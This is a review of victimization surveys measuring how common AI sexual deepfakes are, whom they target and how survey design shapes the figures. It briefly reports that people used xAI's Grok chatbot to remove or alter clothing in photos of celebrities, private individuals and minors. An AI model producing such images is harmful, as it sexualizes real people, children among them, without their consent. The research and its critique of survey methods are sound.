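# Who AI sexual deepfakes harm and how: the evidence from victimization surveys

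## What sexual deepfakes are and how surveys count their victims

A sexual deepfake is an image or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show a real, identifiable person nude or in a sexual way without that person's consent. The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the AI methods that first made such images convincing. Researchers mostly estimate how common this is through victimization surveys, which ask a sample of people whether it has happened to them, including cases they never reported. The results range from about one in fifty adults to more than a third of teenagers. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between groups, but much of it comes from differences in what each research team counted.

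### The definition and its edges

Making a sexual deepfake of someone without consent and forwarding a former partner's real nude photograph to friends are both forms of image-based sexual abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) defines this abuse as creating, taking or sharing intimate images of someone without consent, or threatening to share them. A threat used to extract money, more images or compliance is called sextortion. Some definitions are broader: *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on how generative AI affects investigations of this abuse, includes cyberflashing, the sending of unwanted nude pictures. The 2025 paper also mentions cyberflashing, but its questionnaire left it out. A percentage for "image-based sexual abuse" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which acts the survey counted.

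*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) counts sexual deepfakes as non-consensual intimate imagery because the people in them never consented, and most researchers share this reasoning. Lawmakers have not always agreed. Until 2023, the law on intimate images in England and Wales excluded sexual deepfakes on the ground that a fake does less harm than a real photograph, according to *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025). That paper defines a perpetrator as anyone who makes or shares such an image or threatens to, including someone who makes one and shows it to nobody.

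Hand-edited photographs are harder to distinguish from deepfakes. People were pasting faces onto nude bodies with ordinary photo software long before AI could do it, and researchers call the results "cheapfakes" or "shallowfakes". The person pictured usually cannot tell which program the perpetrator used. In *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025) narrowed 3,148 articles to 64 and found that researchers often include deepfakes in broader categories of abuse or group them with photoshopping. This makes it hard to state the prevalence of deepfake abuse, meaning the share of a defined group who experienced it within a stated period.

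AI can also produce pornography that resembles no real person. Döring and Le (2026) separate these purely synthetic images from deepfakes of actual individuals. Henry (2026), in *AI Tech Abuse*, distinguishes deepfake generators, which manipulate existing photos, video or audio, from generative tools, which build a new picture from a text prompt or a reference image. Either kind can reproduce a real person's likeness, so the choice of tool does not determine whether an image is a deepfake. It can also be unclear whether an image is sexual. The title of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of images on the social network X, is a request that would leave the woman clothed. Such a picture is a sexual deepfake if it presents her in a sexual way, and viewers may disagree about whether it does.

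Many people still say "deepfake pornography". Lazard and colleagues avoid the term because "pornography" traditionally implies that everyone in it consented. Umbach and colleagues kept it when reporting their survey questions because readers recognise it.

Sexual deepfakes date from late 2017, when a Reddit user named "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which female celebrities' faces replaced those of the performers. Other people released free face-swapping software and set up websites to host the videos, including MrDeepFakes, one of the best known. Next came nudify tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude by replacing the clothing with an invented body. Such apps were still widely available in the Apple and Google app stores in January 2026, according to an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*,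 2026). Most recently, general-purpose chatbots began to edit photos on request, including xAI's Grok, which people can use inside X. Making a deepfake now takes less work, and one official portrait is enough source material, as Shultz (2026) points out in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*.

### How a survey produces a percentage

The survey behind both papers by Umbach and her co-authors is worth following step by step because it is large and they published its wording. They ran it in May and June 2023 in six European countries (Spain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Poland) and in the United States, Mexico, Australia and South Korea. The polling firm YouGov recruited respondents from its online panels of people who have signed up to take surveys. It filled quotas so that each country's sample would match its adult population by age, gender and region, and it screened out bots and people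 who rushed through the questions or gave nonsensical written answers. At least 1,600 adults took part in each country, 16,693 in all.

The researchers' main question was whether, since the respondent turned 18, anyone had photographed or filmed them nude or in a sexual way without permission, created such an image, stolen one, threatened to share one, or shared one. The "created" item described an image, made without the respondent's permission, in which their face or body was "digitally altered to represent them in a nude or sexual way". The researchers kept words like "abuse" and "victim" out of the items so that people who had shrugged off the experience would still report it. They put all five items in a single grid because the questionnaire was already long, but acknowledge that separate follow-up questions would have given people a second chance to remember.

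Two features of this wording affect the result, and the first is the period it covers. Respondents report what has happened since they turned 18, so a 60-year-old answers for 42 years and a 20-year-old for two, and anything that happened before then, while they were at school, is left out. Powell, Scott and colleagues, in *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, counted from age 16 instead, which adds two years at an age when many people first exchange intimate pictures. Because the period is open-ended, the answers give no yearly rate, so one such survey can't show whether the abuse is becoming more common.

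The "created" item also does not mention AI, so someone whose classmate pasted her face onto a nude with basic photo-editing software in 2009 should answer yes. Of all respondents, 8.0% answered yes. The researchers then asked these people whether the image was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Only 1.2% of the whole sample reported that someone had created a deepfake video of them, and 2.2% reported that someone had created, shared or threatened to share one. The count leaves out people who did not know whether their video was a deepfake.

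The 8.0% figure includes edits made by hand, and the 1.2% figure excludes still images, which are nearly everything that nudify tools make, so neither is the prevalence of sexual deepfakes. Such details are easily lost when the figures are cited elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that a large group of experts wrote for governments, gives the 2.2% as the share of people who said that someone had generated intimate images of them. It doesn't mention that the question was about videos or that the total included sharing and threats.

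A newer survey comes closer to the definition. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) covers a study of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. The questions covered only the use of AI to create or alter images, including stills, and the sharing of those images or threats to release them. About 7% of respondents had experienced at least one of these since turning 18. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes what is very probably the same survey, with 7,231 respondents recruited by the market-research firm Sago. It covered tools ranging from apps that undress a photo to custom-built models. Respondents still had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved.

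Researchers weight survey answers before they calculate the published percentage. Suppose that women under 35 make up 14% of a country's adults but only 10% of respondents. Each of their answers then counts 1.4 times, and answers from overrepresented groups count less than once. Umbach and colleagues weighted by age, gender and location within each country, and then by each country's population when they combined all ten. Since every country supplied roughly the same number of respondents, an American's answer counts more than fifty times as much as a Dane's in the combined figure, which therefore mostly reflects the largest countries. They also counted respondents who chose "prefer not to say" for every item, between 0.9% and 3.0% depending on the country, as people without such an experience, which lowers the estimate slightly.

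The last step is to calculate the confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the estimate after allowing for chance error in sampling. For a simple random sample, the standard 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimate and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.08 and n = 16,693, the margin is 0.4 percentage points on either side. Umbach and colleagues published an interval of 7.3% to 8.7%, which is nearly twice as wide, mainly because weighting counts some answers much more than others. Their estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 6,000 people.

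That interval accounts only for chance. It does not account for other sources of error: people who join online panels may differ from the rest of the population, people with painful experiences may close the questionnaire when they see its topic, and some victims have never found out. Careless or joking answers can inflate the estimate, which matters a great deal when the event is rare. If 2% of people are victims and another 1% tick the box at random, the estimate is 3%. If there are no careless answers but half of the victims do not know, the estimate is 1%. In *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, Steel (2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, and 36.3% reported that someone had created such an image of them without consent. The standard margin of error for a sample of that size is about four points. Chance cannot explain the gap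 between that result and the single-digit figures for adults, so it must come from the age group, the sample or the wording.

### Images online, reports and interviews

Researchers can also search for the images instead of surveying victims. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, ran the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament through a custom Google search of 200 websites known for deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures and candid shots of women in public life. They got hits for 50 members, but only eight had manipulated sexual imagery of them live on a site. Another 22 appeared on what they call gateway pages, where a link to a nudify app sits beside the person's biography or portrait. Other hits were requests on forums, or search records of pages whose content may be gone or may never have existed.

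This method can count victims who do not know they have been targeted, but it finds only public, searchable material. It misses pictures in private chats or on a perpetrator's own phone, and usually those that a blackmailer sends only to the target. It also requires a list of names, which favours politicians and celebrities. If researchers count videos instead of people, one actress can account for thousands of them. Umbach et al. (2024) cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were sexual images of women actors and musicians, and suggest that such women rarely appear in survey panels. The method is also becoming less effective as large sites disappear. Authorities have seized several, and Shultz, who searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the same way, argues that production is moving to software that perpetrators run on their own computers. Counts made this way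 could therefore fall even if the abuse increased.

When someone reports a deepfake to the police, a hotline or a platform, investigators can examine the image, the account that posted it and sometimes the device that made it, which a survey cannot do. But most victims don't report. In the ten-country survey, 38.8% of people who had experienced any image-based sexual abuse had reported it to the police, an online safety agency or a website or search engine. Younger victims report less often. In an Australian survey of 16- to 18-year-olds, 13.2% of those who had experienced online sexual abuse had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline, while 18.7% had told an AI chatbot, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026). The survey sampled 1,894 people, and ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual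 victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* describes it as the first population-level measure of AI's part in this kind of harm.

The cases that reach the authorities are also unrepresentative. In the ten-country survey, the most common reason for reporting was to get the imagery taken down, which gives people little reason to report if their pictures never went online. A Dutch woman in that survey said, "Nothing was ever posted online, so I couldn't do anything." Police also seldom keep good figures on conduct that is not a separate offence, and Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland had no specific legislation on image-based sexual abuse when Umbach and colleagues chose their countries.

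Interviews cannot show how common sexual deepfake abuse is, but they can reveal the order of events, the tools and source pictures the perpetrator used, the reasons he gives, and consequences that questionnaires leave out. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 Australian adults over Zoom in June 2024, 15 of them victims and 10 perpetrators. Very few other researchers have interviewed perpetrators. The team matched interviewers and participants by gender where possible, because men had disclosed more to other men in earlier work. *There is nothing fake about the harm* uses the same 25 interviews to describe how the abuse affected the victims.

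A recruitment company found the participants by writing to people on its database who had agreed to take part in research. Everyone in the study had therefore recognised the abuse, or their own part in it, and was willing to talk to a stranger about it. Perpetrators who see nothing wrong in what they did, or who fear prosecution, have little reason to respond, and victims who do not know an image exists cannot respond as victims. Thirty-three people came forward as eligible, and 25 were interviewed. The number of invitations is unknown, so the response rate cannot be calculated.

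## How many people have been targeted

Estimates of the share of adults who have been targeted range from about 1.8% to 14.1%, according to *There is nothing fake about the harm*. Estimates for American teenagers range from about 5% to 36.3%, but the higher figure, from Steel, is probably much too high.

### Adults

The oldest figure, 14.1%, comes from *Deepfakes and digitally altered imagery abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2022), based on answers from 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers sexual images digitally altered with any software. The survey took place before the COVID-19 pandemic, when face-swapping programs had been available for about two years, and it asked about experiences since respondents turned 16, so most of the images they reported must have been made with ordinary photo editors.

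The same survey also produced high figures for abuse that involves no alteration. In Australia, 35.2% of respondents reported some form of image-based sexual abuse, compared with 24.5% in Umbach and colleagues' 2023 ten-country survey, even though the earlier figure covers three kinds of abuse and the later one covers five. This is partly because the earlier survey stopped at age 64, and older people report this abuse less often. Some of the difference between 14.1% and later results is therefore unrelated to deepfakes.

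The gap between the 8.0% and the 2.2% in the ten-country survey is easier to follow with 1,000 respondents who answer in the same proportions as the weighted sample. Eighty say that someone made a digitally altered sexual image of them, but only 12 of the 80 remain after Umbach and colleagues' follow-up questions about videos and deepfakes. Of the other 68, some reported still pictures, whether made with a nudify tool or Photoshop, some reported videos altered by other means, and some did not know or preferred not to answer.

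The total rises again because the researchers also counted sharing and threats. Thirteen people say that someone posted or sent a deepfake video of them, and 12 say that someone threatened to. Many people are in more than one group, so the three groups (creation, sharing and threats) contain 22 people rather than 37. Around ten of the 22 did not report that anyone had made a deepfake video of them. A video must be made before it can be shared, so perhaps respondents ticked the act that had affected them and skipped the one it implied. For threats, another possible explanation is that the person making the threat was bluffing.

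The true share of these respondents targeted by any kind of sexual deepfake, including still images, probably lies between 2.2% (confidence interval 1.8% to 2.6%) and 8.0%, though the upper limit is rough. The questionnaire doesn't show where in that range the share falls, but a figure close to 8.0% is unlikely because respondents in their forties and older had spent most of their adult lives without the technology.

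Australia had the highest share of people reporting that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video of them (3.7%), followed by South Korea (3.1%) and Mexico (2.9%), while Belgium had the lowest. Each country had about 1,650 respondents, so 3.7% is about 60 people, and chance error alone is close to a percentage point either way. The order of the top three therefore means little. Respondents also need some idea of what a deepfake is to report one, and only 28.1% of the sample knew even a little about deepfake pornography. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Australians were the most likely to call themselves quite familiar with the subject (8.2%) and South Koreans the least likely (3.0%), yet the two countries had the highest rates.

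The survey that Xinhua covered in 2026 found a rate of about 7%. Its questions covered AI-generated still images but not images edited by hand, so one would expect a result between 2.2% and 8.0%. It is impossible to say how much of the rise from 2.2% is real growth. The later survey also covered only three countries, including Australia, which already had the highest rate in 2023.

### Teenagers

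Four research teams, three of them in the United States, have asked teenagers since 2024 whether anyone has made a sexual deepfake of them. In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 said that someone had created a deepfake nude of them. The share was the same among those aged 13 to 17. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to fight child sexual abuse, ran the survey online from 27 September to 7 October 2024.

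A sample of this size has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, which gives a range of roughly 4.7% to 7.3%. The question covers the creation of still images or videos, whether or not anyone shared them, so a girl counts if she found out that a classmate had made an image and never sent it to anyone. But the result depends on how well respondents understood the term "deepfake nudes", which only 41% had ever heard.

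A year later, Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reached nearly the same figure in a different way. The organisation, which advises families on media and technology, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 44% had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, and 11% to 12% of that group had seen such content featuring themselves. That is about 5% of all the teenagers surveyed (0.44 × 0.115 = 0.051), or fewer than 70 people.

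The 5% can't be read directly as a victimization rate, because the question did not mention consent. Eight per cent of the teenagers had made AI sexual content, and some of them may have used their own photos. The definition was also broad enough to include pictures of people in revealing clothing. But the count would miss teenagers who knew about a fake of themselves and had never seen it. The first two problems could raise the figure and the third could lower it, so its closeness to Thorn's 6% may be partly luck.

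Fowler reports in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* that Supreet Mann, who led the research, thinks the survey may understate the problem because teenagers are reluctant to admit behaviour that would alarm adults. Teenagers in focus groups said that the numbers matched what they saw among their peers or seemed low. Mann's argument applies better to teenagers who make the images than to those who appear in them. The focus groups are weak evidence because a whole school may know about a single incident.

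Steel surveyed the same age group in the same country in January 2025, between Thorn's fieldwork and Common Sense Media's, but got very different results. In his survey, 36.3% of respondents said that someone had created an image of them without their consent, and 33.2% said that someone had shared such an image.

Steel's recruitment method gives some reason for caution. The survey firm Qualtrics approached 9,098 parents on its panel, who could read the questions before deciding. Only 967 of them (about 11%) agreed, and 936 of their children began the survey. Steel then excluded 264 whose stated age was outside 13 to 17 and another 115 who did not finish or who failed the quality checks. The number of wrong ages is concerning because it means that either the panel's records were poor or many people were not answering carefully. Parents who consented may also differ from those who refused,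 and some may have agreed because something had already happened to their child.

The answer format is another reason to doubt the 36.3% figure. Respondents chose between "never" and four frequencies, from once or twice up to regularly, so a teenager who clicked at random would have an 80% chance of reporting that it had happened. But careless answers alone can't explain the figure. If the true share were 6%, about 41% of the sample would have had to click at random to produce 36.3%, and Steel's checks for speeding and repetitive answers should have caught many of them.

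Other results from his survey are just as hard to reconcile with the other evidence. More than half of his respondents (55.3%) said they had used a nudify tool on a picture of themselves, while only 8% of Common Sense Media's larger sample had made AI sexual content of any kind. Steel also found no significant difference between younger and older teenagers in whether they had ever had any of these experiences. That is odd because older teenagers have had more time to have them, although a sample of this size could miss a modest difference.

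Steel calls his figures a lower bound because he left out images made by adults and because victims may not know how widely an image has been shared. A lower bound of 36.3% would be extraordinarily high. If only half of the victims knew about the image, the true share would be nearly three-quarters of American teenagers. The figure deserves little weight as an estimate of prevalence until another team reproduces it.

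The lowest figure for teenagers, about 1.7%, comes from an Australian survey funded by ICMEC Australia. Researchers at Adelaide University and Queensland University of Technology ran it through an online panel in March and April 2026. They sent 39,196 invitations and got 1,894 respondents aged 16 to 18, about one for every 20 invitations. They asked whether anyone had ever used the internet or a mobile phone to share sexual images of the respondent without consent, and 6.4% said yes. Of that group, 26.0% said that at least one incident had involved "the use of any AI".

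Multiplying the two (0.260 × 0.064 = 0.0166) gives about 1.7% of the sample, or some 31 people, with a plausible range of roughly 1.1% to 2.2%. The figures in ICMEC Australia's headings are larger because they are calculated differently. "One in four" is a share of the people whose images someone had shared. "One in 25" counts teenagers who were victims or had a friend who was, and it includes sexual approaches by adults as well as images.

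The 1.7% figure is also an imprecise measure of deepfake victimization. The researchers told respondents that AI use could mean altered images, altered voices or language models such as ChatGPT, so a case in which the perpetrator used a chatbot to write messages would count. Other features of the survey push the figure down. People who answered "don't know" about AI were counted as "no". The opening question excludes threats and images that were made but never shared. It also asks about sexual images "of you", and a girl whose classmate faked a nude of her may not think of it that way, in which case she never reached the item about AI.

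In 2021 the Australian Child Maltreatment Study, a national survey, asked about the same experience and found that 7.6% had had sexual images shared without consent before they turned 18. The 2026 figure of 6.4% is lower, but the researchers regard the two results as consistent. AI thus seems to have become part of a kind of abuse that was already common, without a visible increase in the share of teenagers who report it. However, these figures would not capture a rise in fakes that respondents did not count as images of themselves. Many first incidents also happened years before the survey. The median age at the first incident was 14, so a typical 17-year-old victim was describing something that began in about 2023.

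### Wrong answers and images that victims never hear about

Apart from Steel's, the percentages for AI images are all small, so a few wrong answers can distort them. Suppose 1% of a population are victims and all of them say so, while 1.5% of everyone else wrongly answers yes because they misread the question, clicked carelessly, thought it was funny or had an ordinary leaked photo in mind. Out of 10,000 respondents, 100 victims and about 149 others would answer yes. The survey would show 2.5%, and three out of five yes answers would be false. If 30% of people were victims, the same error rate would add only about one percentage point.

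Victims who do not know about the image answer no, which lowers the survey result. If p is the true share of victims, s the share of victims who answer yes and f the share of non-victims who answer yes, the survey result, including both errors, will on average be s × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives p = (result − f) / (s − f). Nobody knows s or f for any of these surveys, so the values below are only examples.

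| Victims who answer yes | Non-victims who answer yes | True share if the survey finds 2.2% | True share if the survey finds 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

If half of all victims are unaware they were targeted and 1% of non-victims answer yes by mistake, the two errors almost cancel out in a survey that finds 2.2%. In a survey that finds 6%, unaware victims far outnumber the non-victims who answer yes, and the true share is about 10%.

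Researchers can reduce false yeses by asking more than one question. In the ten-country survey, someone clicking at random would rarely have got through all three questions behind the 2.2%. The Australian 1.7% counts only teenagers who gave two matching answers, while Thorn's 6% appears to rest on one. Even so, a few mistaken answers can change a result this small. If ten of the roughly 31 Australian teenagers counted in that figure had answered yes to both questions in error, it would fall from 1.7% to 1.1%.

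Surveys cannot count victims who don't know they have been targeted. Hidden cameras and forwarded photos also leave some victims unaware, but deepfakes probably leave more, because the perpetrator needs only an ordinary photo and no contact with the person in it. Umbach and colleagues note that some people make deepfakes for their own gratification or to practise their skills, and have no reason to tell the victim. Others post them on dedicated sites or in closed groups on Discord or Reddit. A Danish respondent called deepfakes scary because it is hard not to wonder if "you have become a victim yourself without knowing it".

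Thorn's survey comes closest to measuring how many people are targeted without knowing it. Of the 24 respondents who said they had made deepfake nudes of other people, 27% had never shared them. The people in those images had little chance of finding out, as did some people whose images went only to a friend or two. Because the sample is so small, the true share of makers who keep the images to themselves could be anywhere from about one in ten to nearly half.

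The ten-country survey also hints that many people don't know they have been targeted, since 1.0% of adults admitted making a deepfake video and 1.2% said that someone had made one of them. One maker can target many people. Common Sense Media describes a case at Westfield High School in New Jersey, where boys used a nudify app in October 2023 to make explicit fakes of more than 30 female classmates. If makers typically have several targets, more than 1.2% of adults should be in these videos, and many of them must be unaware. The comparison is loose, though, because a large share of deepfake videos show celebrities, and hundreds of makers may have used the same actress.

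Asking people about their friends partly avoids this problem, since a friend may have seen an image that the person in it has not. In Thorn's survey, 13% of respondents personally knew someone who had been a target while under 18, about twice the share who said they were targets themselves. In 2023, 11% of the 1,040 Americans aged 9 to 17 whom Thorn surveyed believed that friends or classmates had used AI tools to make nudes of other children. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found that 12% of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes of someone connected with their school.

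Converting these shares into a prevalence requires knowing how many people each respondent would hear about if they were targeted. If a teenager would hear about any of k friends, and each friend has the same independent risk p, the chance of knowing at least one victim is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A result of 13% fits a true share of 6% if k is a little over two, or 1.7% if k is about eight. Friends' risks also aren't independent. Among teenagers in the Australian survey who had a friend who had experienced online sexual abuse, 39.7% had experienced it themselves, compared with 14.9% of the whole sample.

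### The range that the surveys support

The surveys differ in so many respects that their results only make sense next to the questions behind them.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022) | Before the pandemic | 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Any digitally altered sexual image | 14.1% |
| Umbach and colleagues | May–June 2023 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Someone created any digitally altered sexual image | 8.0% |
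| Umbach and colleagues | May–June 2023 | The same 16,693 adults | Someone created, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video | 2.2% |
| Survey covered by Xinhua | Published 2026 | More than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the US | Someone used AI to create or alter a sexual image, shared one or threatened to | About 7% |
| Thorn | September–October 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Someone created a deepfake nude | 6% |
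| Steel | January 2025 | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Someone created a nude AI image without consent | 36.3% |
| Common Sense Media | Autumn 2025 | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | Respondent has seen AI sexual content of themselves | About 5% |
| ICMEC Australia | March–April 2026 | 1,894 Australians aged 16–18 | Someone shared sexual images, with any use of AI | About 1.7% |

Excluding Steel's study and the two figures that include hand-edited images, the results range from about 2% to 7% for both adults and teenagers. The lowest figures come from questions only about videos or only about sharing. The upper part of the range is a better estimate for sexual deepfakes of all kinds, including still images and images the perpetrator did not share. But it is based on surveys in Australia, Britain and the United States. For the other eight countries that Umbach and colleagues covered, the best available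 figure is still the one for videos.

All of these surveys ask what has happened over many years, so a recent rise has little immediate effect on their results. Suppose the share of people first targeted in a given year jumped from 0.2% to 1%. After a year, the cumulative figure would be only 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, a difference that a survey the size of Thorn's could easily miss. Umbach and colleagues recommend adding questions on image-based sexual abuse to surveys that governments already repeat, such as the National Crime Victimization Survey in the United States and the Personal Safety Survey in Australia.

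The 2.2% in particular is out of date, because the survey took place before people could easily get a chatbot to edit a photo. *There is nothing fake about the harm* describes how users have since asked Grok to remove or alter the clothing in photos of celebrities, private individuals and minors. Umbach and colleagues expected their rates to rise as the images became easier to make, and the share of adults who have had such an experience is probably higher now.

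## Whether women or men are targeted more

Almost everyone who appears in pornographic deepfake videos online is a woman. But when researchers ask ordinary adults and teenagers whether someone has made a sexual deepfake of them, men and boys say yes about as often as women and girls, and more often in the largest survey. Neither kind of evidence covers gender-diverse people well. The ten-country survey had only 93 non-binary respondents, and ICMEC Australia's sample of gender-diverse teenagers was also too small to analyse separately.

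### Who appears in the videos online

In a 2019 count of deepfake videos online, 96% were pornographic (14,056 of 14,678). People often misquote this figure as the share of deepfake victims who are women. The count comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), published by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that built software for detecting deepfakes. In June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues searched for the word "deepfake" on the ten most popular pornography sites and found 802 videos. They found another 13,254 on sites devoted to deepfake pornography, which they located through Google and links from forums. The other 622 were on YouTube and other ordinary video sites.

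All the subjects of the pornographic videos were women. The team collected the names of the people shown in videos on the five largest dedicated sites, usually from the videos' titles, and looked up their gender in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. "We didn't find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man," Ajder said in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. In the non-pornographic deepfakes on YouTube, 61% of the subjects were men.

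This method works only for well-known people, because a student or an office worker normally has no Wikidata entry. Of the people the team did classify, 99% worked in entertainment. The result is strong evidence about celebrities but very little evidence about anyone else.

The figure is also a count of videos, and the same women appear repeatedly. The most frequently targeted woman, a British actress, featured in 257 videos. The top ten women appeared 1,333 times in total, equal to a tenth of all the videos on the dedicated sites. Ajder and colleagues put the number of women targeted on the four sites with viewing figures only in the "hundreds".

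The newest count dates from 2023, when Security Hero, a company that advises people on identity fraud, examined 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites. It found that 98% of the videos were pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted in the pornography were women, according to Euronews (2023). The fact-checking organisation FactCheckNI traced both sets of figures in 2026, after three members of the Northern Ireland Assembly had quoted them in a debate. It concluded that the figures matched the original reports and that the two companies had used similar methods. Because both companies searched the same sort of places, their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

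The content in those places depends on their audience. In the ten-country survey, 9.9% of men and 2.8% of women had watched deepfake pornography of celebrities. Some early tools were also biased toward women as targets. DeepNude, a nudify app that went on sale in June 2019, worked only on pictures of women because its makers had trained it only on women. The counts also leave out still images and, like any search of public websites, miss fakes of men that appear only in private messages.

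Some evidence suggests that women are also targeted more among private individuals. Of the 24 young people in Thorn's survey who said they had made deepfake nudes of others, 74% had made them of girls or women. Because this group is so small, the true share could be anywhere from just over half to nearly 90%. Döring and Le analysed 134 opening posts on Reddit about deepfake pornography from 2017 to 2025 and found that the victims who posted were mostly women, often from the perpetrator's social circle. But women may be more willing than men to ask for help there.

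### What women and men report

In the ten-country survey, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women said someone had made a digitally altered sexual image of them. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups is well away from 1. According to Umbach and colleagues, the earlier survey of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also found that men were more likely than women to report altered images. The gap is wider for deepfake videos.

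| Deepfake video of the respondent | Men | Women | Men's risk divided by women's (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone made one | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.23 (1.39 to 3.58) |
| Someone threatened to share one | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.91 (1.18 to 3.10) |
| Someone shared one | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.52 (0.93 to 2.46) |

The confidence interval for sharing includes 1, so that difference could be due to chance. In a sample this size, 1.6% of men is about 127 people and 0.7% of women is about 60.

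The text of the 2024 paper gives a different ratio for threats. Umbach and colleagues write that men were 2.6 times as likely as women to have been threatened and 1.9 times as likely to have threatened someone else. Their table has these the other way round, at 1.91 and 2.64. The percentages show that the table is right. Among men, 1.6% had been threatened, compared with 0.8% of women, a ratio of at most about 2.2 even allowing for rounding. For threatening someone else, the shares were 1.5% and 0.6%, a ratio of 2.5.

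Men and women reported image-based sexual abuse as a whole at nearly the same rate, 22.7% and 22.3%. They were also about equally likely to say that someone had filmed or photographed them without permission, or had shared a real or fake image of them. Men more often reported altered images, stolen images (11.3% against 8.2%) and threats. The published figure for women who had been threatened, 14.5%, is probably a misprint. It is identical to the figure for all respondents, as is its confidence interval, and it is inconsistent with the 15.7% reported for men and the stated women-to-men ratio of 0.86. The correct figure is probably about 13.5%.

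South Korea was the only country surveyed where significantly more women than men reported some form of image-based sexual abuse (24.0% of women, 13.6% of men). Belgium had the only other statistically significant difference, with more men (18.4%) than women (13.4%) reporting abuse. The South Korean figures cover all forms of abuse, and Umbach and colleagues did not break down altered images by both country and sex, so it isn't known whether South Korean women also report more deepfakes than men.

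There are reasons to be careful with the South Korean answers too. RMIT University's *1 in 7 adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*, a press release on the sextortion results from the same survey, gives 19.1% as the share of South Korean women who had been threatened and 15.2% as the share who had both received and made such a threat. If both are percentages of all the South Korean women surveyed, about four in five of those who had been threatened had also threatened someone else. Some of them may have misunderstood a translated question. Umbach and colleagues also noted an unusually high share of bisexual respondents in South Korea, which may mean that the people who agreed to take part were not typical.

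#### The Australian teenagers

The clearest apparent evidence that boys are the main targets of AI-facilitated abuse comes from ICMEC Australia. Among teenagers whose sexual images someone had shared without consent, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls said AI was involved. The researchers concluded that AI-facilitated victimisation "disproportionately targeted boys".

These are percentages of victims, and the two groups of victims differ in size. Someone had shared sexual images of 5.0% of the 952 boys in the survey and 7.5% of the 908 girls. Multiplying gives the share of all boys and all girls:

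- Boys: 0.375 × 0.050 = 0.019, or 1.9%, which is about 18 boys.
- Girls: 0.197 × 0.075 = 0.015, or 1.5%, which is about 13 girls.

The rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for boys than for girls. With numbers this small, the survey is compatible with anything from a rate about 0.8 points higher for girls to one about 1.6 points higher for boys. If four of the 18 boys had misread the question, the rates would be the same.

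The larger gap between 37.5% and 19.7% exists mostly because girls have their images shared without AI much more often. Excluding the AI cases, about 6.0% of girls and 3.1% of boys had their images shared. Girls and boys were about equally likely to have images shared with AI, which is a change in the pattern, but AI had not made boys the main targets. In the 2021 national survey, 10.9% of girls and 3.8% of boys reported image sharing of any kind.

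The question about AI also covered more than fake images. A boy who sent a real nude to a scammer posing as a girl with AI-generated photos could correctly answer yes, although nobody had made a deepfake of him. Among those whom adults had asked online for sexual talk or pictures, 19.8% of boys and 3.2% of girls reported that AI was involved, which suggests that this happens. These were about 1.5% of all boys surveyed and 0.5% of all girls, or some 15 boys and four girls.

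Thorn's American survey did not find that either sex was consistently targeted more. The highest rates were among younger teenage boys and young adult women, with 10% of each group reporting a deepfake nude of themselves, compared with 6% overall. Only 82 respondents had been targeted. If each combination of sex and age band had about 200 people, 10% would be about 20 people, with a margin of error of around four points.

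### Possible reasons for the conflict

The absence of famous women from survey panels can't explain why men report being targeted at a higher rate than women. The ten countries have well over 200 million adult women, so the survey's 0.7% rate for women corresponds to more than 1.4 million. Adding 10,000 actresses and singers would raise that rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Repeated videos of the same women don't resolve the conflict either. If the 13,254 videos on the dedicated sites showed 500 famous women and 500 men who each appeared once, men would make up about 4% of the videos. Deeptrace found no men, so almost all the people on those sites were women even when each person is counted once.

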